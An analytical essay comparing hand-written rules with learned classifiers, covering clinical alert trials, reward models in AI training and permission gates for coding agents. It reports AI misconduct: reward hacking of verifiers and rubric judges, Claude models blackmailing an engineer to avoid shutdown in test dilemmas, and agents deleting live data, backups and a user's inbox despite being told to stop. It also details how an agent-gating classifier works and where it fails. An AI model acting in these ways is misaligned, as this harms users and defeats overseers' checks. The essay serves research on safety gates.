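Better settings have not eliminated needless shocks. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports a rate of 7% over four years with modern programming. It also notes that devices rely mainly on heart rate to judge whether a patient is about to collapse, although many other factors matter. A classifier could in principle consider more of them. The article proposes something simpler, a phone application that would let patients confirm they need treatment or hold it off. This would help with slower rhythms, during which patients often stay alert, but not when a patient has fainted.

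So far, learned methods have contributed mostly to diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* reports that neural networks can detect a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with an AUROC above 0.90. It also predicts that AI will help doctors work through the many recordings from implanted monitors, smart watches and defibrillator vests. There appears to be no randomised trial in which a learned classifier decides when an implanted or wearable device delivers a shock.

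Public defibrillators analyse the heart's rhythm and allow a shock only if it looks dangerous. Regulators have accepted their software largely on tests with recorded rhythms. Under performance goals that the American Heart Association published in 1997, the software should recognise more than 90% of samples of ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, and withhold a shock for more than 99% of normal samples. Both written rules and learned classifiers can be tested this way. However, the goals call for a minimum of only 100 normal samples, and by the rule of three, software that makes no errors on 100 samples could still have a true error rate of 3%.

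Agreement with labelled heart-rhythm recordings is a better standard for an automated external defibrillator than for an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD). Bystanders attach the external device to people who have already collapsed, and ventricular fibrillation almost never ends by itself. An ICD monitors people who are going about their day, and their fast rhythms may end within ten seconds without treatment. A classifier that labels recordings very accurately could therefore still treat too soon in an ICD.

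### A written rule for sepsis

An alert that calls a nurse may prompt treatment that is not easy to reverse, even if the alert itself seems to be. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from SCREEN, the largest randomised trial of an alert based on a simple written rule.

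The alert used a score called qSOFA, which counts three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It went off if a patient's record showed at least two of them within 12 hours. In *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the message went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it.

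At first the software ran silently on all 45 wards. The researchers then switched on visible alerts in five wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had them. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, suits hospitals that intend to adopt a system everywhere. But most patients without alerts are treated early in the trial and most patients with alerts are treated late, so anything else that changes over time can distort the result. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the COVID-19 pandemic began during that period.

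Before adjustment, the rate of in-hospital death within 90 days was nearly the same with visible alerts (3.2%) as without them (3.1%). After adjustment for the time period and differences between wards, the risk was 15% lower with alerts (relative risk 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93), or about one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

Both results can be right. If the underlying death rate rose from 3.1% to 3.7% during the pandemic and the alerts cut it by 15%, about 3.1% of patients would have died in each group. Some evidence supports such a rise. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and weakened immune systems were also more common in the alert group. But the finding of a benefit then depends entirely on estimating the rise correctly, and by the final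 months every ward had alerts, leaving none for comparison.

Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit minuscule and argues that the trial should not change what hospitals do. The physician who wrote it objects in particular that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later would count as alive. The alerts seem to have led to some overtreatment. The odds of starting dialysis rose by 20% (interval 11% to 31%), and the odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can cause, rose by 30% (3% to 65%), but fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure.

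Nurses acknowledged 73% of the alert messages. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids within 12 hours for 14% of patients with visible alerts, compared with 7% of those with silent alerts. A more accurate rule would still have relied on the same staff to order treatment.

### Learned alerts

A much smaller trial had already reported a large effect from a learned sepsis alert. It ran in two intensive care units in San Francisco from December 2016 to February 2017. All 142 patients were monitored by the hospital's existing detector, a written rule that applied thresholds to vital signs and laboratory results, and 67 of them were randomly assigned to have a learned alert as well. Every hour, the classifier scored these patients from 0 to 100, based mainly on vital signs and age, and the charge nurse received a phone call if a score passed 80.

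Six of the 67 patients with the learned alert died in hospital (9%), compared with 16 of the other 75 (21%). The difference is 12 percentage points, but with so few patients the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 24. Two more deaths in the first group would have made the result statistically insignificant. The average hospital stay fell from 13.0 to 10.3 days. This drop was significant only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a change in one direction. A standard two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. Two of the researchers worked for the company that made the classifier.

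The trial also made two changes at once in the learned group, adding a second detector and a phone call to a senior nurse. The researchers accepted that the call might have helped simply by drawing attention to very sick people. Staff gave antibiotics almost three hours earlier in that group, which either the detector or the call could explain.

Later trials have been larger. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a neural network that estimates a hospital patient's risk of death from an ECG. Physicians in the alert group received a warning if a patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of the general population. People set that cut-off by hand, and about 10% of the patients exceeded it.

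Among 15,965 patients of 39 physicians, 3.6% died within 90 days in the alert group and 4.3% in the group without alerts (hazard ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.99). The upper end of that interval means almost no effect. The reduction came mainly from patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.90), as expected if the alerts caused it, and those patients also received more intensive care. Cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which looks too good. Given the number of patients flagged, that 0.2% must represent only one or two deaths, and the interval runs from a 44% reduction to a 99% one. Many of the researchers may profit from sales of the system.

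*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a related trial of an AI alert for heart attacks, which covered 43,234 patients in Taiwan. The paper reports that, for heart attacks treated through the emergency department, the alert cut the median time to reopening the blocked artery from 96 minutes to 82. Faster treatment is a more modest outcome than survival, but it is easier to attribute to the alert.

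The strongest result so far comes from CONCERN, a US system that analyses nurses' records. Nurses tend to check on patients and write about them more often when something worries them, even before vital signs change. Liu explains in a summary for physicians that the classifier uses what nurses write, and when and how they write it, to mark each patient green, yellow or red. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 0.64 (interval 0.53 to 0.78).

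CONCERN's advantage may come more from its inputs than from learning. Nobody tested a simple written rule on the same records, such as an alert when a nurse makes twice as many unscheduled checks as usual. The system also depends on nurses continuing to record their worries the same way once they know the records determine a patient's colour rating.

Evidence that learned alerts save lives is still limited. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found nine studies of AI tools in live use on general medical patients, six of them randomised. Care improved fairly consistently. In one trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, a flag from a learned model and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of those four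 was randomised. Taj and colleagues concluded that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and how they respond as on how well the model ranks patients.

### No direct test of rule against classifier

None of these trials assigned some patients to a written rule and others to a learned classifier while keeping the response the same. The San Francisco trial came closest, but its classifier group also had the written rule, so it tested adding a classifier to the rule rather than replacing the rule. A direct trial may exist, since Taj and colleagues excluded studies that compared algorithms only with each other.

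Comparing results across trials does not show whether learned alerts work better than hand-written rules. The Taiwanese ECG alert, which was learned, and the Saudi sepsis rule reduced deaths by almost the same proportion. Dividing the ECG alert's effect by the sepsis rule's gives a ratio of 0.98 (interval about 0.80 to 1.19), so learning appears to add nothing. Replacing the ECG alert with CONCERN gives 0.75 (interval 0.61 to 0.93), so learning appears clearly better. The result depends on which trials are compared, because they also differed in their patients, in what the alerts looked for and in how staff were supposed to respond.

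A trial comparing two hospital alerts directly would have to be very large. Suppose 3.1% of patients die with a written rule and a classifier would lower that by a tenth, to 2.8%. Researchers would need about 47,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomised whole wards. They could save effort by running both alerts silently and randomising only the patients on whom the two disagree, since the others would get the same alert either way. Sjövall and Persson (2022), in *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*, used part of this approach in Malmö, Sweden, running a learned sepsis alert on all 305 patients but displaying it for only one group. This let them measure its accuracy on patients whose care it had not changed.

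Needless ICD shocks are common enough to study in a smaller trial. If a classifier halved the share of patients who get one within four years, now 7%, a trial with about 630 patients per group would probably detect the difference. But it would be too small to exclude a small risk of death from missed shocks. Even if nobody in the classifier group died for want of a shock, the upper 95% confidence limit, by the rule of three, would be almost 5 such deaths per 1,000 patients, while 35 per 1,000 would be spared a needless shock. The trial could therefore not rule out that the classifier does more harm than good unless a needless shock is at least a seventh as bad as a death.

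## Training experiments: rule-based and learned rewards for AI models

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces many outputs, a scorer gives each a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the scorer wrongly gives a high reward to some kind of output, the model tends to produce more of it.

Training is therefore a severe test of a scorer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. A scorer that wrongly accepted one ordinary output in 100,000 would look almost perfect on a fixed set of test cases, but it would make about 50 such mistakes over this training run, and each one would push the model towards similar outputs.

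Rewards differ from gates on irreversible actions. Scoring an output too highly doesn't delete any files, and developers who notice the error can correct the scorer and train the model again. Rewards are also under more pressure than most gates, because a model in training gets far more attempts to exploit them than a fraudster gets against a gate. These experiments are most relevant to gates for AI agents, because an agent may have trained against a reward similar to the gate.

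### Over-optimising a learned reward

It would take too long for people to score millions of outputs, so developers often have people compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer they will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against such a reward model for a long time. To avoid the cost of human judges, they treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones.

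The small reward model's score kept rising. The true score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Let *d* be the distance the language model has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

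Here *α* mainly reflects the early improvement and *β* how fast the reward model's errors outweigh it. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, true quality peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and returns to its starting level at about 7.4. Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its formula is *d*(*α* − *βd*). They chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

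The decline in this curve needs an explanation beyond random error, such as systematic errors on outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. Suppose a reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better in true quality. Picking answers with higher rewards would therefore still raise true quality on average, though only half as much as the reward.

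Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the benefit of extra data is small, because the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Skipping the reward model and training directly on people's preferences does not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits that method.

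A classifier is less accurate on cases selected for their high scores than on ordinary cases. An agent selects cases this way when it rewords a blocked request until the classifier approves it.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried replacing part of the learned reward with written criteria. They used this method to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

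The researchers began with a policy on how to answer each kind of request. A request for help with a crime, for instance, calls for a brief apology and a refusal without a lecture. They broke the policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", and wrote rules that rank the combinations. For a harmful request, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above any answer that helps.

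A language model then read each answer and estimated the probability that each proposition was true. A weighted sum of about 20 such numbers, *φ*, was added to an ordinary reward for helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The researchers used a program to fit the weights *w* to computer-generated examples rather than choosing them by hand. The weights were fitted so that, as far as possible, a better-ranked answer beat a worse one by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness reward gives 3 to a harmful answer and 1 to a polite refusal. If the rules subtract 2.5 from the harmful answer and add 1 to the refusal, the totals become 0.5 and 2, so the refusal wins by 1.5 points, which meets the one-point target.

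This is a model-read rule because a language model decides which refusals are judgmental, and how accurately the rule is applied depends heavily on the model. On answers the researchers labelled themselves, the smallest grader judged 44% of propositions correctly and the largest 94%.

Mu and colleagues compared the method with a reward model trained on safety ratings from people. Human evaluators judged the resulting chatbots:

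| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules have the better combined score, which weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. Compared with training on human ratings, training on the rules produced 2.7 percentage points more unsafe answers and 12.3 points fewer needless refusals. If both percentages apply to equal numbers of requests, the rules are better only when an unsafe answer is less than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. On the researchers' automated test, the threshold is about two. For a gate where a wrongful action is ten times as bad as a missed one, the model trained on human ratings would have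 been the better choice.

The experiment also showed how a learned reward can acquire a rule nobody wrote. The first model trained on human ratings refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the rated examples for harmless requests included a refusal marked as bad, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These examples made up about 1% of the reward model's training data, but they were enough to cause the refusals. The researchers added more bad refusals and used the corrected model in the comparison above. With written rules, a reader can see that refusing a harmless request ranks as unacceptable.

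Mu and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour that people can break down into explicit, easily judged propositions. They kept a learned reward for helpfulness and did not try to reduce it to rules.

### DeepSeek's division of labour

DeepSeek divided the work in a similar way. It trained R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic, using only written rules to reward the model. The model had to put its final answer in a set place, where a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, the model's code was run on a set of tests. A second rule rewarded the model for marking where its reasoning began and ended. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

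DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to fix this would also have required a lot of computing power. But no simple program can tell whether advice is helpful or safe, so for the next model, R1, DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge helpfulness, and another on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

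*DeepSeek-R1* used the preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The paper includes an example in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

DeepSeek based this choice on experience, not a controlled comparison. It also offers only limited support for using written rules to trigger irreversible actions. A program can check a sum against the known answer, but few irreversible actions have a known answer to check against. DeepSeek used a learned classifier to judge whether an output is safe, which is the judgment closest to deciding whether an irreversible action should go ahead.

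### Strict and learned checkers in mathematics

Even with an answer key, a verifier has to decide whether a model's answer matches the key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared verifiers, first on stored answers and then as rewards in training. When the best-known rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. A rule may reject "3 hours" because the key has "180 minutes", or 0.5π because the key has 90°.

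The same rules rejected more correct answers as models improved, because better models solved harder problems, whose answers can take more forms.

Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model reconsidered only the answers that the rules had rejected. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different verifiers and measured its best average score on six mathematics tests. Before training, it scored 41.0.

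| Verifier | Best average score | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | Stable |
| Rules, then a general language model | 57.3 | Stable |
| Rules, then the same language model after training as a verifier | 55.6 | Exploited after about 450 rounds |

The extra training had made the language model a better verifier on stored answers, raising the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, but it had also made the verifier worse to train against. During reinforcement learning, the rewards it gave suddenly jumped, while an independent check of the same answers showed a steep fall in quality. The model being trained had learned to give answers such as a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier often accepted.

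This hybrid allowed the learned verifier to overturn the rules' rejections but not their approvals, so any trick that fooled the verifier led to a wrong acceptance. If both had needed to approve, the rules would have stopped the "{", but they would also have kept blocking every correct answer they failed to recognise. Accepting more correct answers was worth some risk in training, but a similar risk probably would not be worth taking when the action is permanently deleting a database.

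The general language model gave a stable result in training, but it could still be exploited. When Huang and colleagues tested it directly with 13 kinds of trick answer, it accepted empty symbols such as "{" 24% of the time. They suspect that the model being trained was not strong enough to discover this weakness. A gate that has held up against one agent may therefore fail against a more capable one. Gao and colleagues had found that larger language models did not over-optimise a reward more than smaller ones, but they tested only two sizes.

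Some learned verifiers were hard to fool. One, xVerify, gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. In the tests that Huang and colleagues highlight, no type of trick fooled its larger version more than 1.1% of the time, and its rewards stayed in line with the independent check throughout training. Verifiers that explained their verdicts were generally easier to fool, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a trick answer can steer the written reasoning. That is a problem for anyone who wants a gate that explains its decisions.

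Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where rules can identify most correct answers, and combining rules with a learned verifier where they cannot. For the learned part, the researchers prefer a model that outputs a verdict directly.

### Rubrics

For tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice, developers now often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and rate their importance. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. If an answer meets criteria with weights of 1 and 0.3 but misses one with a weight of 0.7, its reward is 1.3/2, or 0.65.

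In another version, the judge saw the whole list but chose an overall score. This worked best, with results on a medical test up to 31% higher than when the judge rated answers without a rubric. The fixed weights were easier to inspect but more brittle. One general list for all questions did worse than a separate list for each, much as Kaplow's argument about rules for varied cases would suggest.

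Readable criteria do not prevent over-optimisation. A model can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy summary, whatever the content. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and had a stronger judge score it on a separate medical test. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score from the weaker judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell by about 22 points from its peak.

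*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults that can cause this. The judge may credit an answer for meeting a criterion that it does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. It reports no such trend with a strong judge, but judges who did not see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A more accurate judge cannot correct for a criterion missing from the rubric.

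Models don't always exploit flaws in their reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Models exploited the bias in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. They found it sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to appear in good answers. In the other two settings, the habit was probably too rare for the model to come across. On a medical test, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. A short trial could have missed the problem, since some of the biases had no visible effect for more than 400 steps.

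Making the rule less predictable is one partial remedy. Yang and colleagues randomly dropped 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always worked. Late in training, the stronger judge's average score on science questions was 57.4% with half the criteria dropped, compared with 50.4% with none dropped. Scores still fell by 16 points from their peak. Dropping criteria slows exploitation but does not improve the criteria themselves.

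One weakness of replacing criteria during training is that the updates respond only to behaviour the model has already shown (*RubricArmor*, 2026). Another approach is to use exact checks wherever they exist and rubrics for the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which this mixture did better than either kind of reward alone.

### Training an agent on its own gate

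*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) links rewards and gates most directly, using an existing gate for AI agents as a teacher. A program had turned short written policies into exact rules for the gate, such as refusing a payment if the user never named the recipient and the account has no record of them. The gate gives the same verdict on the same input and identifies the rule behind each refusal.

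An agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model attempted simulated banking, travel and office tasks, during which it came across planted instructions from attackers. Yu then trained it on pairs of attempts at the same task. The preferred attempt succeeded without breaking a rule, and the rejected one stopped right after the first forbidden action. To find out whether the gate's verdicts mattered, Yu also tried other kinds of rejected attempt:

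| Rejected attempts used in training | Later attempts with a forbidden action | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 37.2% | 12.4% |
| Failures without a forbidden action | 31.9% | 6.5% |
| Attempts in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% |
| Attempts that the gate flagged | 10.3% | 0.5% |

The agent clearly learned something from the gate's verdicts that it did not learn from ordinary failures, and some of this carried over to new situations. When Yu left the office tasks and their rules out of training, the share of office attempts with a forbidden action still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. With the gate switched on, it intervened in 8.8% of attempts, down from 39.2%. Yu recommends leaving the gate in place after training, since the agent still attempts some forbidden actions.

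The agent achieved part of this by avoiding whole types of action. Payments that the rules allowed fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. On travel tasks that required a change such as a new calendar entry, success fell from 64.3% to zero. In a separate airline test, an agent produced by a related method broke no rules in 60 simulated conversations because it never changed a booking. It still completed 31.7% of the tasks, more than the original agent. Because violation rates don't count missed actions, an agent can have a low rate and still fail to take many actions it should.

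The exact rules also contained mistakes. In 26 of the 71 successful attempts that the gate flagged before training, it had refused something the user had asked for. Yu could trace these errors because the gate gave a rule for each refusal, and recommends replaying an agent's past attempts through the gate before using it for training. Actions that the gate wrongly allowed are harder to spot, because the same gate measured the results. For example, it allows some payments to recipients already in the account's history even if an attacker requested them, and Yu's figures do not count those as violations.

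### Principles and cases

Yu's agent learned from examples of right and wrong actions. Anthropic has tested whether a model behaves better in new situations if it also learns why actions are right or wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which the company's Claude models had sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate written examples instead of pursuing a reward.

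Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

A set of examples in which Claude advised people on their own dilemmas worked equally well, though it contained about one twenty-eighth as much text and did not resemble the test. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of principles, its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

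In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are stronger evidence for explaining cases than for replacing cases with principles. The advice data also consisted of cases, and it differed from the other examples in subject, format and quality. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their methods work. They also did not test a model that reads a rule and applies it to decide whether an action may proceed, though their results suggest that giving the model the reasons for the rule might help it with cases the rule's writers did not foresee.

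A model can do well on tests that resemble its training data and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas.

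## Tests of permission gates for AI agents

Even a well-trained agent will sometimes propose a destructive action, and a permission gate may be the last chance to stop it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) cites an April 2026 incident in which a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the storage volume behind a company's live service and every backup of that volume. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own use of its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, the agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction. In another, it tried to restructure a live database. In these cases the agent went further than the user wanted while trying to help, and no attacker was involved.

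A permission gate has to sit outside the agent, between a proposed action and its execution, because the agent may not follow an instruction to be careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

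The obvious gate is to have a person approve each action, but people soon stop reading the requests. Claude Code's users approve between 93% and 97% of them, by Anthropic's figures, though this is weak evidence of inattention because most requests are harmless. Stronger evidence comes from software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), who described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

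### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these approvals with a hybrid gate. It handles a proposed action in up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with narrow types of action that the user has approved in advance.
2. Another fixed rule allows edits to files inside the project, because programmers can review and reverse them with version control.
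3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model. It answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the model flags the action, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.

The last two steps apply rules that a model reads. More than twenty are included by default, against actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and releasing software to a live service. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so neither can lead it to approve an action. Anthropic also found that including this material made the gate worse at catching overreach.

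When the gate blocks an action, it returns a reason to the agent, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the gate escalates to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

Some categories of action can never be approved in auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The model still determines which uploads belong to the category.

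The model does not check actions that the fixed rules allow, and the reasoning step does not check actions that the quick step passes. A careless allow rule is therefore dangerous. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is running.

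Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in default on every plan from release 2.1.283.

### Its errors on real actions

Anthropic tested the gate on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached. For each of the 52, either an employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards.

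| Version of the gate | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick step only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick step, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The first figure in the bottom row is fairly precise, but the second is based on about nine misses in 52 overreaching actions. The full gate's true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% (95% interval). The sample also excludes any overreach that nobody noticed.

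Whether the reasoning step is worth having depends on how bad an overreaching action is compared with a needless block. Suppose that one action in 1,000 overreaches. Over a million actions, the reasoning step would release about 81,000 harmless actions that the quick step alone would have blocked, but it would also let through about 100 more overreaching ones. That is worthwhile only if an overreaching action is, on average, less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. After a needless block, the agent usually has to make just one more attempt, so the reasoning step may be worthwhile when the risk is a deleted branch but not when it is the loss of a company's only database. Auto mode treats both cases the same way unless someone adds the database to the list of things it must never touch.

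Because the base rate is low, only about one in six of this gate's blocks would be correct on the same assumption. Programmers can tolerate this because the agent keeps working after a block. A gate with the same error rates that stopped all work each time would be very annoying.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. If a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, the model might treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases it treated an earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic has tried rewording the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix so far have outweighed the benefits. Yan cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems also missed some actions that went beyond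 what the user had authorised when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

A longer list of dangerous commands would not solve this problem, since the model already classified the commands as dangerous. A written rule could avoid it by requiring something checkable, such as the exact branch name in the user's message. However, the rule would also block many deletions that the user wanted but had described loosely.

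### People against the classifier

Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

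The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier alone stopped 800 commands, the testers alone stopped six, both stopped 137, and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did by itself. This matters because auto mode's last resort after repeated blocks is to ask the user, who may be no more attentive than the testers were.

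The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the test favoured the classifier in some ways. The commands were clearly dangerous in themselves, so the classifier seldom had to judge whether a vague request covered them, the task it does worst. The testers had no data of their own at risk. The study also tested only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate of needless blocks comes from a different test on an earlier version.

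Anthropic also reports a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Another model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often harm occurred across all sessions.

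On synthetic attacks by an outside company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if a person who reviews one important change a week reads it more carefully than a tester reads a fiftieth prompt, but the study did not examine this.

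### Rules that a model reads

Auto mode's instructions are long, and the wording of such rules makes a large difference. Beno tested this with 28 rules from a commercial gate for coding agents. The gate uses decision models, a new type of language model that takes a description of a case and a list of questions and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Ordinary code then compares the probabilities with a threshold and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

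The test set had 2,643 invented agent actions. Some were hazardous, and others only looked hazardous, such as a dry run, a move to the trash or a deletion command quoted inside a note. Beno kept 1,108 of them back for the main test and compared two versions of each rule. One gave a single-sentence definition, and the other added examples of what the rule covers and what it does not. For Jev 1.14, the model that Beno's company chose for its product, the results were:

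| Rule text | Hazards detected (recall) | Harmless actions interrupted | Hazardous actions missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 89.3% | 30.6% (77 of 252) | 3.1% |
| With examples and counterexamples | 98.2% | 4.8% (12 of 252) | 1.3% |

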